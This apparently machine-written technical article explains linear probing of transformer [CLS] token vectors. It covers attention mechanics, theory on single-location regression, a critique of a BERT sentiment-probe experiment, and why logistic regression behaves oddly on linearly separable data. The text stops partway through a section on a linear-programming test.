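# Linear probing of a transformer's [CLS] token: what linear separability shows about what the model has learned

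## What are a [CLS] token, a linear probe and linear separability?

Linear probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal vectors contain. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records one vector for each, and then trains a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from that vector alone, such as whether a film review is favourable. The network itself does not change. Much of this work concerns transformers, the family of networks behind current language models and many image models. In a transformer, the recorded vector often belongs to [CLS], a special token with no content of its own. It is placed at the front of the input so that its vector can summarise the whole input.

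Even if the simple classifier gets every training example right, this doesn't necessarily show that the network has learned the property. The conclusion depends on how the network computes the vector and on what even a simple classifier can do in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

### Tokens, layers and self-attention

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the language model of the same name, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. BERT first replaces each token with a vector it has learned for that token. This vector is the same wherever the token appears, so BERT adds a second vector for the token's position and a third for whether it belongs to the first or second of two sentences. The sum is the token's input embedding, or its vector at layer 0. In BERT-base, the smaller of the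 two published versions, every vector has 768 numbers, so each token is a point in a space of d = 768 dimensions.

The vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer turns the whole sequence of vectors into a new sequence of the same length, so every token has a separate vector at every layer. The first step in a layer is called self-attention. For each token, the layer computes a weight for every token in the sequence, forms a weighted sum of their (transformed) vectors, and adds the result to the token's own vector. The weights depend on the vectors, so "bank" may draw heavily on "river" in one sentence and on "loan" in another. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Information passes from one token to another only through self-attention.

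In BERT, every token can draw on tokens to its left and right. In models that generate text from left to right, such as the GPT series, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can hold a summary of the whole input.

### Where [CLS] came from and what training does to it

Because a transformer produces a vector for every token and a classifier takes only one, Devlin and colleagues put a [CLS] token in front of every input and fed that token's final-layer vector to the classifier.

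The information in that vector depends on how the model was trained. BERT was trained on two tasks. In one, it predicted hidden words from the vectors at their positions, so this task shapes [CLS] only indirectly, through attention. The other task, next-sentence prediction, uses [CLS] directly. The model receives two sentences and predicts from the [CLS] vector whether the second followed the first in the source text, as it did half the time, or was picked at random. BERT was right in 97 to 98 percent of cases. But this task is narrow, and Devlin and colleagues note in a footnote that the vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", that is, without further training of the whole model on the task at hand. So if a probe finds sentiment in the original BERT's [CLS] vector, that information is a by-product of training on these two tasks.

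*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map, and then treats the patches as words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens, and a learnable [CLS] vector in front makes 197. In supervised training on labelled photographs, a classification head, which is a small network that turns the final [CLS] vector into class scores, learned to predict each photograph's class. The largest training set had 303 million photographs in 18,000 classes. A linear probe for those same classes will do well because training optimised the [CLS] vector for predicting them.

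*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presents DINO, a method that trains a vision transformer without labels. DINO takes several random crops of one picture and passes them through two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. A projection head turns each copy's [CLS] vector into a probability distribution. Training adjusts the student so that its distribution matches the teacher's, even when the student receives a small crop and the teacher a large one. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so the teacher adds no outside knowledge. This training favors [CLS] vectors that hold what different crops of the same picture have in common. A linear classifier, trained with labels on the frozen features, reached 80.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

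Its successors keep this loss on [CLS] and add another on the patches. *DINOv2* (2023) was the first of them to do this, and *DINOv3* (2025) scaled the model up to 6.7 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional vectors. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) notes that most pre-training methods for vision transformers apply a loss only to [CLS], while some apply one only to the patches.

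*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) shows how much this choice matters. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues trained one vision transformer to classify from [CLS] and another to classify from the average of its patch tokens, then fitted linear classifiers to individual tokens at each layer. In the model with [CLS], single patch tokens from the higher layers were poor at predicting the class of the image. In the other model, a single patch token did about as well as all of them together. The training signal, rather than a token's position at the front of the sequence, therefore determines where a summary of the image forms.

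### Four vectors that can stand for the whole input

"The [CLS] representation" can mean two different things in BERT. One is the raw [CLS] vector, h, which exists at every layer. The other is the "pooler" output, which BERT's code computes from the final-layer vector with one extra dense layer:

pooler output = tanh(W·h + c)

W is a learned matrix, c is a learned vector, and tanh maps every number into the range between −1 and 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the hidden layer of the next-sentence classifier, between the encoded [CLS] vector and the output layer. The pooler output is easy to confuse with the raw [CLS] vector, but a linear probe can succeed on one and fail on the other. Because of the tanh, a flat boundary between classes in the pooler output corresponds to a curved boundary among the raw vectors.

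Mean pooling averages the final vectors of all tokens, giving [CLS] no special role. *LMK > CLS* (Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes mean pooling and the raw [CLS] vector as the two most common choices in text encoders, with little consensus on which to use. Averaging dilutes a signal that is present in only a few tokens. [CLS] can learn which tokens to weight, but in long texts it gives more weight to the beginning. Google's text-embedding model, described in *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), uses mean pooling, which beat a learned attention-based pooling in its developers' tests. Some vision models, such as Swin v2 and PVT v2, have no [CLS] token and average over patches instead (*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, 2026).

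In a left-to-right language model, a [CLS] token at the front receives no information from the tokens after it. Its vector is therefore the same for every input, so classification needs a different vector. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports results for a Llama model with a learnable [CLS] token at the front. On a five-class task, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) was 0.301 with the [CLS] vector and 0.853 with the last token's vector. On a 14-class task, the [CLS] vector's F1 score was zero.

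The last token is the only position that can draw on the entire input, and last-token pooling has become the usual choice for probing these models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), for example, uses it in all its main experiments. But it may not be the best choice. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three left-to-right models, fitting a logistic probe for each of 17 concepts. The score was the probability that the probe ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it. Last-token pooling averaged 0.764, while the best rule, which pools over windows of tokens, averaged 0.780. Rules that read the front of the sequence scored near the bottom. The gap between last-token pooling and the best rule is small overall, but it ranged from 0.042 to 0.113 on concepts of medium difficulty.

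As with BERT, there is also a mismatch between how the vector is trained and how it is used. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that training shapes the last token's vector to predict the next token, not to summarise a sentence. Developers of embedding models therefore often train the model further. According to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), Qwen3 Embedding keeps the left-to-right restriction and uses the last token, whereas LLM2Vec lifts the restriction and adapts the model so that averaging the token vectors works well.

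### The linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer and a vector, runs the frozen model on N labelled inputs, and stores the N resulting vectors. "Frozen" means that nothing in the model changes from here on. For a property with two classes, 0 and 1, the probe is usually logistic regression. It has a weight vector w with d entries and a single number b, and it gives each stored vector h the score

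w·h + b

where w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A positive score means class 1 and a negative score class 0. To train the probe, the researcher converts the score into a probability for class 1, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjusts w and b to lower the cross-entropy loss. That loss is −log p for an example of class 1 and −log(1 − p) for an example of class 0, averaged over the examples, so a confident mistake costs a lot. Accuracy is the share of examples whose score has the right sign. On BERT-base the whole probe has 769 adjustable numbers, against 110 million in the model.

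Researchers began training classifiers on the internal vectors of language models around 2015, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The practice of putting a linear classifier on every layer and comparing the results goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016). Their paper, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compares the probes to thermometers that take readings throughout the network without disturbing it. Linear probes suit this role because their training problem is convex. It has no inferior local solutions, so the readings depend on the vectors rather than on chance during training.

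Their main finding was that the probe's error fell steadily from layer to layer in image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network for ImageNet, the error on held-out images fell from 94 percent after the first block to 31 percent after the last, with a drop at almost every step. Training directly pushed only the last layer to make the classes easy for a linear classifier to separate, so the improvement in earlier layers was a side effect.

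### Linear separability

The equation w·h + b = 0 describes a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the flat equivalent in 768. Two classes of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all points of one class on one side and all points of the other class on the opposite side.

The four corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), can be labelled so that a line separates the two classes, or so that no line does. If the two right-hand corners are class 1 and the two left-hand corners are class 0, the vertical line x = ½ separates them. If instead (1,0) and (0,1) are class 1 and (0,0) and (1,1) are class 0, no line separates them. This labelling is called XOR, "exclusive or", because a point is in class 1 when exactly one of its coordinates is 1. A separating line would need a score w₁x + w₂y + b that is positive at both class-1 corners and negative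 at both class-0 corners. Adding the two class-1 scores would then give w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the two class-0 scores would give w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which is a contradiction. Of the 16 ways to assign two classes to the four corners, only XOR and its reverse can't be separated by a line.

XOR also shows how a network's layers can make classes linearly separable. If we give each point a third coordinate, z = xy, which is 1 at the corner (1,1) and 0 at the others, the plane x + y − 2z = ½ separates the classes. The new coordinate adds no information, since it is computed from x and y, but it makes a flat boundary possible. Alain and Bengio make the same point about their probes. A later layer can't contain more information about the input than an earlier one, but the probes improve with depth because the network rearranges the information into a form that is convenient for a linear classifier.

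### From a perfect probe to a claim about learning

If a probe on the [CLS] vector classifies all N training examples correctly, the examples are by definition linearly separable, because the probe's w and b define a separating hyperplane. People usually go further and infer that the model must represent the property linearly, and that it must have learned this representation because nobody built it in by hand. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) reason similarly in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*, taking the high accuracy of logistic regression on BERT's [CLS] vectors as evidence that pretrained transformers build internal representations of a sentence.

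Linear separability alone doesn't show that the separation is more than an accident or that it came from training. A separating hyperplane may exist for almost any labels if there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features could fit random labels, which would make its results meaningless. Even a separation that isn't accidental can exist without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights, before any training, cut a linear probe's test error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

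## How does information about the input reach the [CLS] token?

At layer 0, the [CLS] vector contains no information about the input. In BERT, its token, position and segment embeddings are the same for every input. A linear probe therefore gives every input the same score w·h + b and puts them all in the same class. With two equally common classes, the probe's accuracy is 50%, as Marion and colleagues confirmed for BERT. Vision transformers also start with a [CLS] vector that is identical for every image.

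Since tokens exchange information only through self-attention, whatever a probe finds in [CLS] at a later layer must have arrived that way.

### One attention head's update of [CLS]

Each layer has several attention heads (twelve in BERT-base) with separate learned matrices. To update [CLS], a head computes a query vector q from the [CLS] vector. From every token i, including [CLS] itself, it computes a key vector kᵢ and a value vector uᵢ. It then computes a score and a weight for each token, and finally a weighted sum:

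score: sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √m

weight: aᵢ = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + … + e^s_L)

output: o = a₁u₁ + … + a_L·u_L

Here m is the number of entries in a key and L is the number of tokens. The second formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer maps o back to d dimensions with one more learned matrix and adds the result to the old [CLS] vector. This addition is known as a skip connection, because the old vector skips the computation and carries over unchanged. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of each vector before or after this step.)

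The attention output at [CLS] is a sum, so it splits exactly into one term per token and head. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses this split on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The paper directly compares the term each image patch adds to [CLS] with the vectors of words.

In a small example, the input has three tokens, [CLS], "plot" and "dull", each with a two-entry vector. The [CLS] vector starts at (1, 1), and the head's scores for the three tokens are 0, 0 and 2.

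| Token | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0 | 0.11 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "plot" | 0 | 0.11 | (1, 0) | (0.11, 0) |
| "dull" | 2 | 0.79 | (0, −2) | (0, −1.57) |

The last column adds up to (0.11, −1.57), so the new [CLS] vector is (1.11, −0.57). If we replace "dull" with "witty", which has the same attention score but the value vector (0, 2), the new [CLS] vector is (1.11, 2.57). A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = −1 outputs 0 for both inputs at layer 0. After the update it outputs −1.57 for "dull" and +1.57 for "witty", so one attention step has made the two inputs linearly separable.

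In a text of 100 tokens where all the other scores are 0, a score of 2 gives "dull" a weight of only 0.07. But the softmax is exponential, so a score of 5.9 brings the weight back to 0.79.

In the first layer, the [CLS] vector is the same for every input, so its query is too. Each head therefore scores tokens along the same direction in every input. In later layers, the query depends on the input, and the other tokens' vectors have also changed. In "not dull", for example, the vector for "dull" may already contain information from "not" when [CLS] attends to it.

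### A task with one relevant token

Marion and colleagues designed a statistical task, single-location regression, that isolates what a head does in the first layer. An input consists of L tokens X₁, …, X_L, each a vector with d entries. A single token, at a random position J, determines the output:

Y = X_J·v* + noise

The direction v* is fixed but unknown, and J changes from input to input. A second hidden direction, k*, makes it possible to find the relevant token, because that token is a Gaussian random vector with mean √(d/2)·k*, while all the others have mean zero.

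The motivating example is a text with a question and an answer, where only the answer's sentiment matters. Several words may be positive or negative and have a large component along v*, but only one of them is in the answer. k* represents the combination of being a sentiment word and being in the answer. A predictor that used only v* would mix in the question's sentiment.

If we knew both directions, we could pick the token with the largest X·k* and output its X·v*. Marion and colleagues make this trainable by replacing the hard choice with a softmax:

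prediction = softmax(λXk)·Xv

X is now the matrix with one token per row, so Xk is a list of L scores and Xv is a list of L candidate answers. The number λ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest score. This is the same computation as the [CLS] row of a one-head attention layer when keys and values are single numbers. The [CLS] embedding only supplies the query, which is the same for every input, so it multiplies all scores by the constant λ.

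A linear predictor, with one weight for every entry of every token, does badly on this task because it must fix in advance how much each position counts. If J is equally likely to be any position, the best linear predictor gives every position the same small weights, which amounts to a linear probe on the average of the input embeddings. Ignoring noise, always predicting zero has a mean squared error of γ², where γ² is the variance of the relevant token's entries. The best linear predictor lowers this by γ⁴/(γ² + L − 1). With γ² = ½, that removes a third of the error for 2 tokens, 5 percent for 10 and half a percent for 100. The advantage over a constant prediction shrinks quickly as inputs get longer, but disappears only in the limit.

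For the proofs, Marion and colleagues replaced the softmax with erf, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, applied to each token's score separately. They showed that with the true k* and v*, this predictor's error falls to the noise level, the lowest possible, as d grows. This requires L to grow more slowly than d, and λ to shrink so that λ√d goes to infinity while λ√L goes to zero. The relevant token's score is about λ√(d/2), which grows with d, so its weight approaches 1. The other tokens have scores of about λ with random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel. With BERT's 768 dimensions, 10 tokens, γ² = ½, no noise and λ = d^(−0.4), their formulas give an error of about 0.06 for the attention predictor, compared with 0.47 for the best linear predictor and 0.5 for a constant.

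### Finding the two directions by training

That result takes k* and v* as given. A model has to learn them, and the error is not a convex function of k and v, so gradient descent could get stuck. Marion and colleagues prove that with a constant λ and small enough steps, gradient descent converges to k* and v* from almost any starting point in a set where k is orthogonal to v*, v is orthogonal to k*, and k and v are orthogonal to each other. It may also converge to −k* and −v* instead, but the minus signs cancel in the prediction.

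In practice nobody can choose such a starting point, because it depends on the unknown directions. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so a random start lies close to the set, but the proof doesn't cover nearby points. In simulations with d = 400 and 10 tokens, gradient descent from random starts recovered both directions if λ decreased during training. With λ fixed at 0.9 it found v* but only part of k*, and with λ fixed at 0.1 some runs found neither. The theorem also uses the exact expected error, which would take unlimited data to compute, but simulations with small random batches behaved similarly.

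Marion and colleagues also trained a complete transformer layer on the task, with softmax, layer normalisation and a feed-forward network. They put an untrained random vector in the [CLS] position and predicted Y with a linear map from the [CLS] output. The layer solved the task, and its weights lined up with k* and v*. This setup is close to linear probing, except that the linear map was part of the training, which pushed the layer towards an output that a linear map could use. Training a probe on a frozen model does not change the model's output.

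Marion and colleagues make strong assumptions: the tokens are independent Gaussian vectors, every input has the same length, the model has one layer, and exactly one token matters. In real sentences, words depend on each other, and the sentiment may depend on several of them. When Marion and colleagues made the output depend on two tokens and used two heads, the error was still low, but each head aligned only partly with its pair of directions. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies several heads in a version of the task where the direction marking the relevant token changes with every sequence. *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression* (2026) also allows several relevant tokens, and uses the attention weights to estimate their positions.

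Another difference from probing is that Y is a number, not a class, but there are similar results for classification. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) cites a 2023 proof that an attention model of this kind reaches good accuracy after three steps of gradient descent and beats linear regression on averaged tokens.

### Why softmax works better than linear attention

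*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) restores the softmax and lets the input length vary. It proves that softmax attention reaches the lowest error any predictor could achieve on the task, even when the relevant token is hard to identify.

The reason is that softmax matches Bayes' rule here. In the main version of the task, the relevant token differs from the others only by a shift along k*. The probability that token i is the relevant one, given all the tokens, is then proportional to e raised to a multiple of Xᵢ·k*. Dividing by the sum over all tokens gives the softmax weights. A head with the right k therefore weights each candidate answer by the probability that it comes from the relevant token. The resulting prediction has the lowest possible expected squared error.

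Linear attention replaces the exponential with a weight of 1 plus the score. Many theoretical papers study it because it needs less compute on long inputs and is easier to analyse. But its weights grow too slowly with the score to single out one token among many. In a second version of the task, the relevant token is the one with the largest component along k*. Softmax attention can bring the error down to zero for any length. For linear attention, the formula of Duranthon and colleagues gives an error of 0.66 with 10 tokens and 0.93 with 100, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The error is even higher when inputs vary in length, because linear attention doesn't normalise its weights.

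These results assume unlimited data. When the number of examples is only proportional to d, softmax is no longer optimal, but it still had a lower error than linear attention in every setting that Duranthon and colleagues tried. Their formula for this case comes from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but the formula closely matched simulations. They also point to a comparison of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, in which alternatives to softmax attention did about as well as softmax on general language tests but worse on tests that require retrieving a fact from a long text, which is the kind of task the theory describes.

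### How [CLS] fills up in trained vision transformers

In the theory, [CLS] collects its information from the raw input in a single step. Trained vision transformers have many layers, and the patches exchange a lot of information before much of it reaches [CLS].

In 2021, Raghu and colleagues measured how much of each token's vector came through the skip connection and how much the layer added. In the first half of the network, the [CLS] vector came mostly through the skip connection, while the patch vectors changed a good deal. In the second half, this pattern reversed. In their model trained with [CLS], each patch's final vector was most similar to its own part of the image. This similarity was much weaker in the model trained with average pooling. Using a separate summary token seems to let the patches keep more local information, which fits the earlier finding that single patches predicted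 the class poorly in the [CLS] model.

But patch tokens in a [CLS] model can hold a lot of information about the class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) tested this in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* without training a probe. They multiplied each token's vector by the model's own final classification matrix, which normally receives only the last [CLS] vector, and checked which class scored highest. In the last layer of a model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the correct class scored highest for 60.73 percent of patch tokens. This seems to conflict with the results of Raghu and colleagues, but the models had different training data, and Raghu and colleagues used a probe trained on ten images per class instead of the model's own classifier.

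Vilas and colleagues then blocked parts of the attention. The figure fell from 60.73 to 0.12 percent when patches could not attend to other patches, but didn't change when they could not attend to [CLS]. So in this model the patches build up class information among themselves, which [CLS] can then collect. Patches that don't show the object also take part. When the object's patches were removed from the input, the correct class still came first for 38.68 percent of the background patches.

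Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that [CLS] relies heavily on such background patches, and call this "lazy aggregation". The patch whose final vector was most similar to [CLS] lay inside the box around the object in only 42.7 percent of images, against 68.4 percent for a convolutional network, where they used the average over the image in place of [CLS]. Accuracy did not fall when they covered more than half of the image, starting with the patches most similar to [CLS], but it fell sharply when they covered the least similar patches first. The model evidently needs the image content of the object's patches, but by the last layer the vectors that most resemble [CLS] belong to the background. Similarity alone doesn't show whether these background patches passed class information to [CLS] or received it from there.

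Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, found that information flows from [CLS] into some patches and back again. They studied a large DINOv2 model with 24 layers, in which a few background patches develop unusually long vectors and receive much of the attention from [CLS]. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches drew heavily on [CLS]. Their vectors lengthened sharply from about layer 17, and [CLS] began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. Blocking all attention from patches to [CLS] shortened these vectors by 76.3 percent on average. It also cut the share of attention that [CLS] gave them from 0.286 to 0.115, although the intervention didn't directly alter that attention. These results are compatible with those of Vilas and colleagues, whose smaller, supervised model could build class information in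 its patches without [CLS].

All this makes it hard to tell from attention weights where the content of [CLS] came from. People often plot the last layer's attention weights over the image as a map of what the model used. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested such maps by splitting the final [CLS] vector into the part from the patches and the part from the skip connection. In the three smaller DINOv2 models, the patches contributed substantially in the last layer. In the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, the skip connection dominated because the [CLS] vector was almost finished one layer earlier. Some DINOv2 models also have registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and give the model somewhere to store information about the whole image. In the largest of these models, [CLS] drew mainly on the registers. For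 one image, the patches' contribution was almost exactly orthogonal to the full attention output, so a map of the patch weights would have explained almost none of that output.

Part of the difficulty may be that [CLS] and the patches have different roles but go through the same weights. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that trained models partly compensate for this in the layer normalisation just before attention, which lowers the cosine similarity between [CLS] and the patches to about zero or below. Shared weights can do this because the two kinds of token have their largest values in different dimensions, and the normalisation scales each dimension separately.

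Marouani and colleagues then gave [CLS] its own normalisation weights throughout the model, and its own query, key and value matrices in the first third of the layers. The patch vectors became more useful for marking out objects, as the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 64.5 to 66.6 percent. The accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet barely changed, from 85.4 to 85.2 percent. A linear probe for image class can therefore score about the same on two models in which [CLS] and the patches exchange information quite differently.

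## What did linear probes on BERT's [CLS] token find?

Alongside their theory of a simplified attention layer, Marion and colleagues ran a small experiment on BERT. They wanted to show that a real language model also collects the relevant part of a text in its [CLS] vector. They based their conclusion about BERT on a linear probe that made no mistakes on more than 15,000 training sentences.

### The sentences and their labels

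The task is to judge the sentiment of the second of two sentences and ignore the first. Marion and colleagues generated the text from templates. The training set has two patterns:

- The city is [sentiment adjective]. [Pronoun] [colour] [animal] is [adverb] [sentiment adjective].
- The city is [sentiment adjective]. [Pronoun] [sentiment adjective] [animal] is [adverb] [colour].

Each slot has a short, hand-picked list of words, and the templates are filled with the combinations of these words. Some slots can stay empty, so the sentences vary in length. For example, the first pattern could produce "The city is dirty. Her brown dog is very nice." In the second pattern, this becomes "The city is dirty. Her nice dog is very brown." Both are labeled +1 because the label depends only on the sentiment adjective in the second sentence.

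A classifier can't do this from the set of words alone, because swapping "dirty" and "nice" in the first example changes the label to −1. Reading the word at one fixed position doesn't work either, because the second pattern has a colour where the first has the decisive adjective. The classifier must identify the relevant adjective and determine whether it is positive. These two tasks correspond to the two hidden directions, k* and v*, in single-location regression.

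Marion and colleagues' description of the data contains a mistake. It gives "nice", "clean", "cute" and "delightful" the label +1, and "delightful", "mean" and "dirty" the label −1. If "delightful" had had both labels, identical sentences would have had opposite labels, and no classifier could have reached 100 percent accuracy. The second "delightful" is probably a slip for "nasty", which is in their list of adjectives but under neither label.

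### Thirteen probes and five sets of sentences

Marion and colleagues used bert-base-uncased without fine-tuning it. This version of BERT-base (12 layers, d = 768) ignores capital letters. For each layer from 0 to 12, they trained a separate logistic regression on the [CLS] vectors of the training sentences.

They then tested the probes on four other sets. The first, the baseline, keeps the training patterns and sentiment adjectives but changes other words, such as the animals and adverbs, so no training sentence reappears. The second uses sentiment adjectives that are not in the training data. The third keeps the old adjectives but uses a new pattern, which opens with "Hello, how are you? Good evening," and continues with a sentence about an animal. The fourth combines the new pattern with new adjectives. Each set is split evenly between the two labels, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

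At layer 0, the accuracy was the expected 50 percent. For the other layers, Marion and colleagues report only averages over layers 1 to 12:

| Data | Sentences | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 15,552 | 100% |
| Baseline test | 4,608 | 95% |
| New adjectives | 3,072 | 64% |
| New pattern | 144 | 75% |
| New pattern and new adjectives | 96 | 69% |

### The conclusion from separability

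Marion and colleagues argue that because 15,552 is much larger than 768, it is "far from trivial" that a hyperplane separates the training data. They conclude that the model must construct a linear representation of the input inside the [CLS] token.

The first step is sound. The training set has about 20 examples per dimension, so if the labels were random and the points were in general position, a separating hyperplane would be extremely unlikely to exist (though sentences built from a few word lists vary less than the same number of independent sentences). The labels must therefore be systematically related to the [CLS] vectors.

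The second step is weaker if "the model constructs" means that BERT learned to do this in training. The only control Marion and colleagues report is layer 0, and its result was certain in advance because the [CLS] vectors there are all identical. So this control doesn't show that the layers need trained weights to bring the information to [CLS]. A BERT with random weights also has attention, so its [CLS] vector varies with the input from layer 1 onwards. Running the same probes on an untrained BERT would address this.

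They also conclude from the test results that the representation is "to some extent universal", meaning robust to changes in wording and sentence structure. The 95 percent accuracy on the baseline test supports this for animals and adverbs, which have no bearing on the label. Accuracy on new sentiment adjectives, a harder case, was 64 percent. That is above chance but weak support for "universal", since a classifier that knew the answer for 28 percent of the sentences and guessed the rest would score the same.

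### What the averages hide

No accuracy can exceed 100 percent, so an average of exactly 100 percent means that all twelve layers reached it. (An average rounded to 1.00 would leave room for more than 900 mistakes among the 186,624 classifications, but Marion and colleagues call the accuracy perfect and the data linearly separable.)

This includes layer 1, where [CLS] has gone through only one round of attention. A single layer is evidently enough to make all the training sentences separable, so the perfect score is not evidence of the deeper processing people may mean by a representation of a sentence. It also can't show which layer makes sentiment easiest to read, because all twelve tie. Alain and Bengio could follow progress from layer to layer in their image classifiers because their probes' error was still well above zero.

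The layers may differ a lot on the test sets. An average of 64 percent could mean 64 percent at every layer, or 50 percent at six layers and 78 percent at the other six. In the second case, six layers would be no help with new adjectives and six would be fairly good. The baseline average of 95 percent could also come from two layers at 80 percent and ten at 98.

Scores on the two smallest test sets could also be off by several points by chance. An accuracy p measured on n independent sentences has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.7 percentage points for the 96 sentences with a new pattern and new adjectives and 3.6 for the 144 with only a new pattern. The probes unexpectedly scored higher when both the pattern and the adjectives were new (69 percent) than when only the adjectives were (64 percent), but the gap is only about one standard error. Averaging over layers does little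 to reduce the chance error if the layers make mistakes on the same sentences.

Even these standard errors are probably too small. Predictions for sentences with the same adjective are likely to be right or wrong together, so the 3,072 sentences with new adjectives effectively provide only as many separate test cases as there are new adjectives. More detailed results would be easy to get, since Marion and colleagues published their code and their experiments run in less than an hour on an ordinary laptop.

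### Why 100 percent is proof and 99 percent is not

Marion and colleagues used the logistic regression in scikit-learn, a standard software library, and don't state how strongly they regularised it (how much they penalised large weights). This doesn't affect the training result, because a perfect training score proves separability no matter how the classifier found its weights. Anyone can check the separability by computing the N scores and comparing their signs with the labels.

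A score below 100 percent doesn't prove that the classes aren't linearly separable. Logistic regression minimises the cross-entropy loss, not the number of mistakes, and by default scikit-learn adds a penalty of half the squared length of w to the total loss. The weights that minimise the sum of the loss and the penalty may misclassify some points even though other weights would classify them all correctly.

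For example, suppose 100 points lie on a line, 99 of class 0 at x = 0 and one of class 1 at x = 1. Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the classes. But with the default penalty, the best weights are about w = 0.97 and b = −4.6, which give the class-1 point a score of about −3.6. The probe therefore assigns it to class 0 and gets 99 percent accuracy, even though the data are perfectly separable. Correcting this mistake would take a much larger w, which would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the loss.

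The units of measurement also affect whether a penalised probe succeeds. If we multiply all the x values by 100, a small w can separate the classes and the probe succeeds. Separability itself doesn't depend on units. Candès and Sur (2018) point out in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix never creates or destroys a separating hyperplane. So a penalised probe that fails on raw [CLS] vectors may still succeed after we rescale the dimensions.

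Training can also stop too soon. Scikit-learn's solver stops after 100 iterations unless the user raises the limit, and a few points may still be on the wrong side of the boundary then.

### Why the weights grow without limit

Without a penalty, logistic regression on separable data has no best solution. In the example with 100 points, w = 2 and b = −1 give every class-0 point a score of −1 and the class-1 point a score of +1. This classifies every point correctly, with an average loss of log(1 + e^−1), or 0.313. Doubling both numbers keeps the boundary at x = ½ but lowers the loss to 0.127. Multiplying them by ten instead lowers it to 0.00005. Scaling them up further always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

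*Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives the general form of this argument, which holds for separable data in any number of dimensions. Statisticians have long called this problem the non-existence of the maximum likelihood estimate. Candès and Sur distinguish three cases. Complete separation is linear separability as defined earlier. In quasi-complete separation, the best hyperplanes have no point on the wrong side, but some points lie exactly on them. In overlap, every hyperplane has at least one point on the wrong side. Albert and Anderson proved that logistic regression has a finite solution only if the data overlap.

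Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how the weights grow. Gradient descent moves the weights a little at each step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose that w* is a separator. At any finite w, a small move along w* raises the score of every class-1 point and lowers the score of every class-0 point, so the loss falls. There is therefore no finite w where gradient descent could come to rest. (They leave out b, which can be included by adding a constant 1 to every vector.)

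As the weights grow, the loss of each point shrinks exponentially with its score, so almost all of the remaining loss comes from the points closest to the boundary, and these points determine the direction in which the weights move. Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the hyperplane whose distance to the nearest points is as large as possible. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, w can converge to a different direction.

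The length of w grows slowly. After t steps it is roughly proportional to log t, so it only about doubles between the thousandth step and the millionth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training during this period as mostly lengthening the weights and only slightly changing their direction. Growing weights are a sign of separability, but they grow so slowly that waiting for them to diverge is a poor test.

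When the data are separable, the size of a probe's weights also means little, because it depends on the penalty or on when training stopped. The probabilities that the probe computes from its scores mean little for the same reason. In the example, the probability for the correct class is 73 percent with w = 2 and b = −1, and 99.995 percent with both ten times as large, although the decision boundary is the same.

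### A test that gives a definite answer

Linear programming can settle the question without a loss function or a penalty. If the labels yᵢ are +1 and −1, the data are separable exactly when some w and b satisfy

yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

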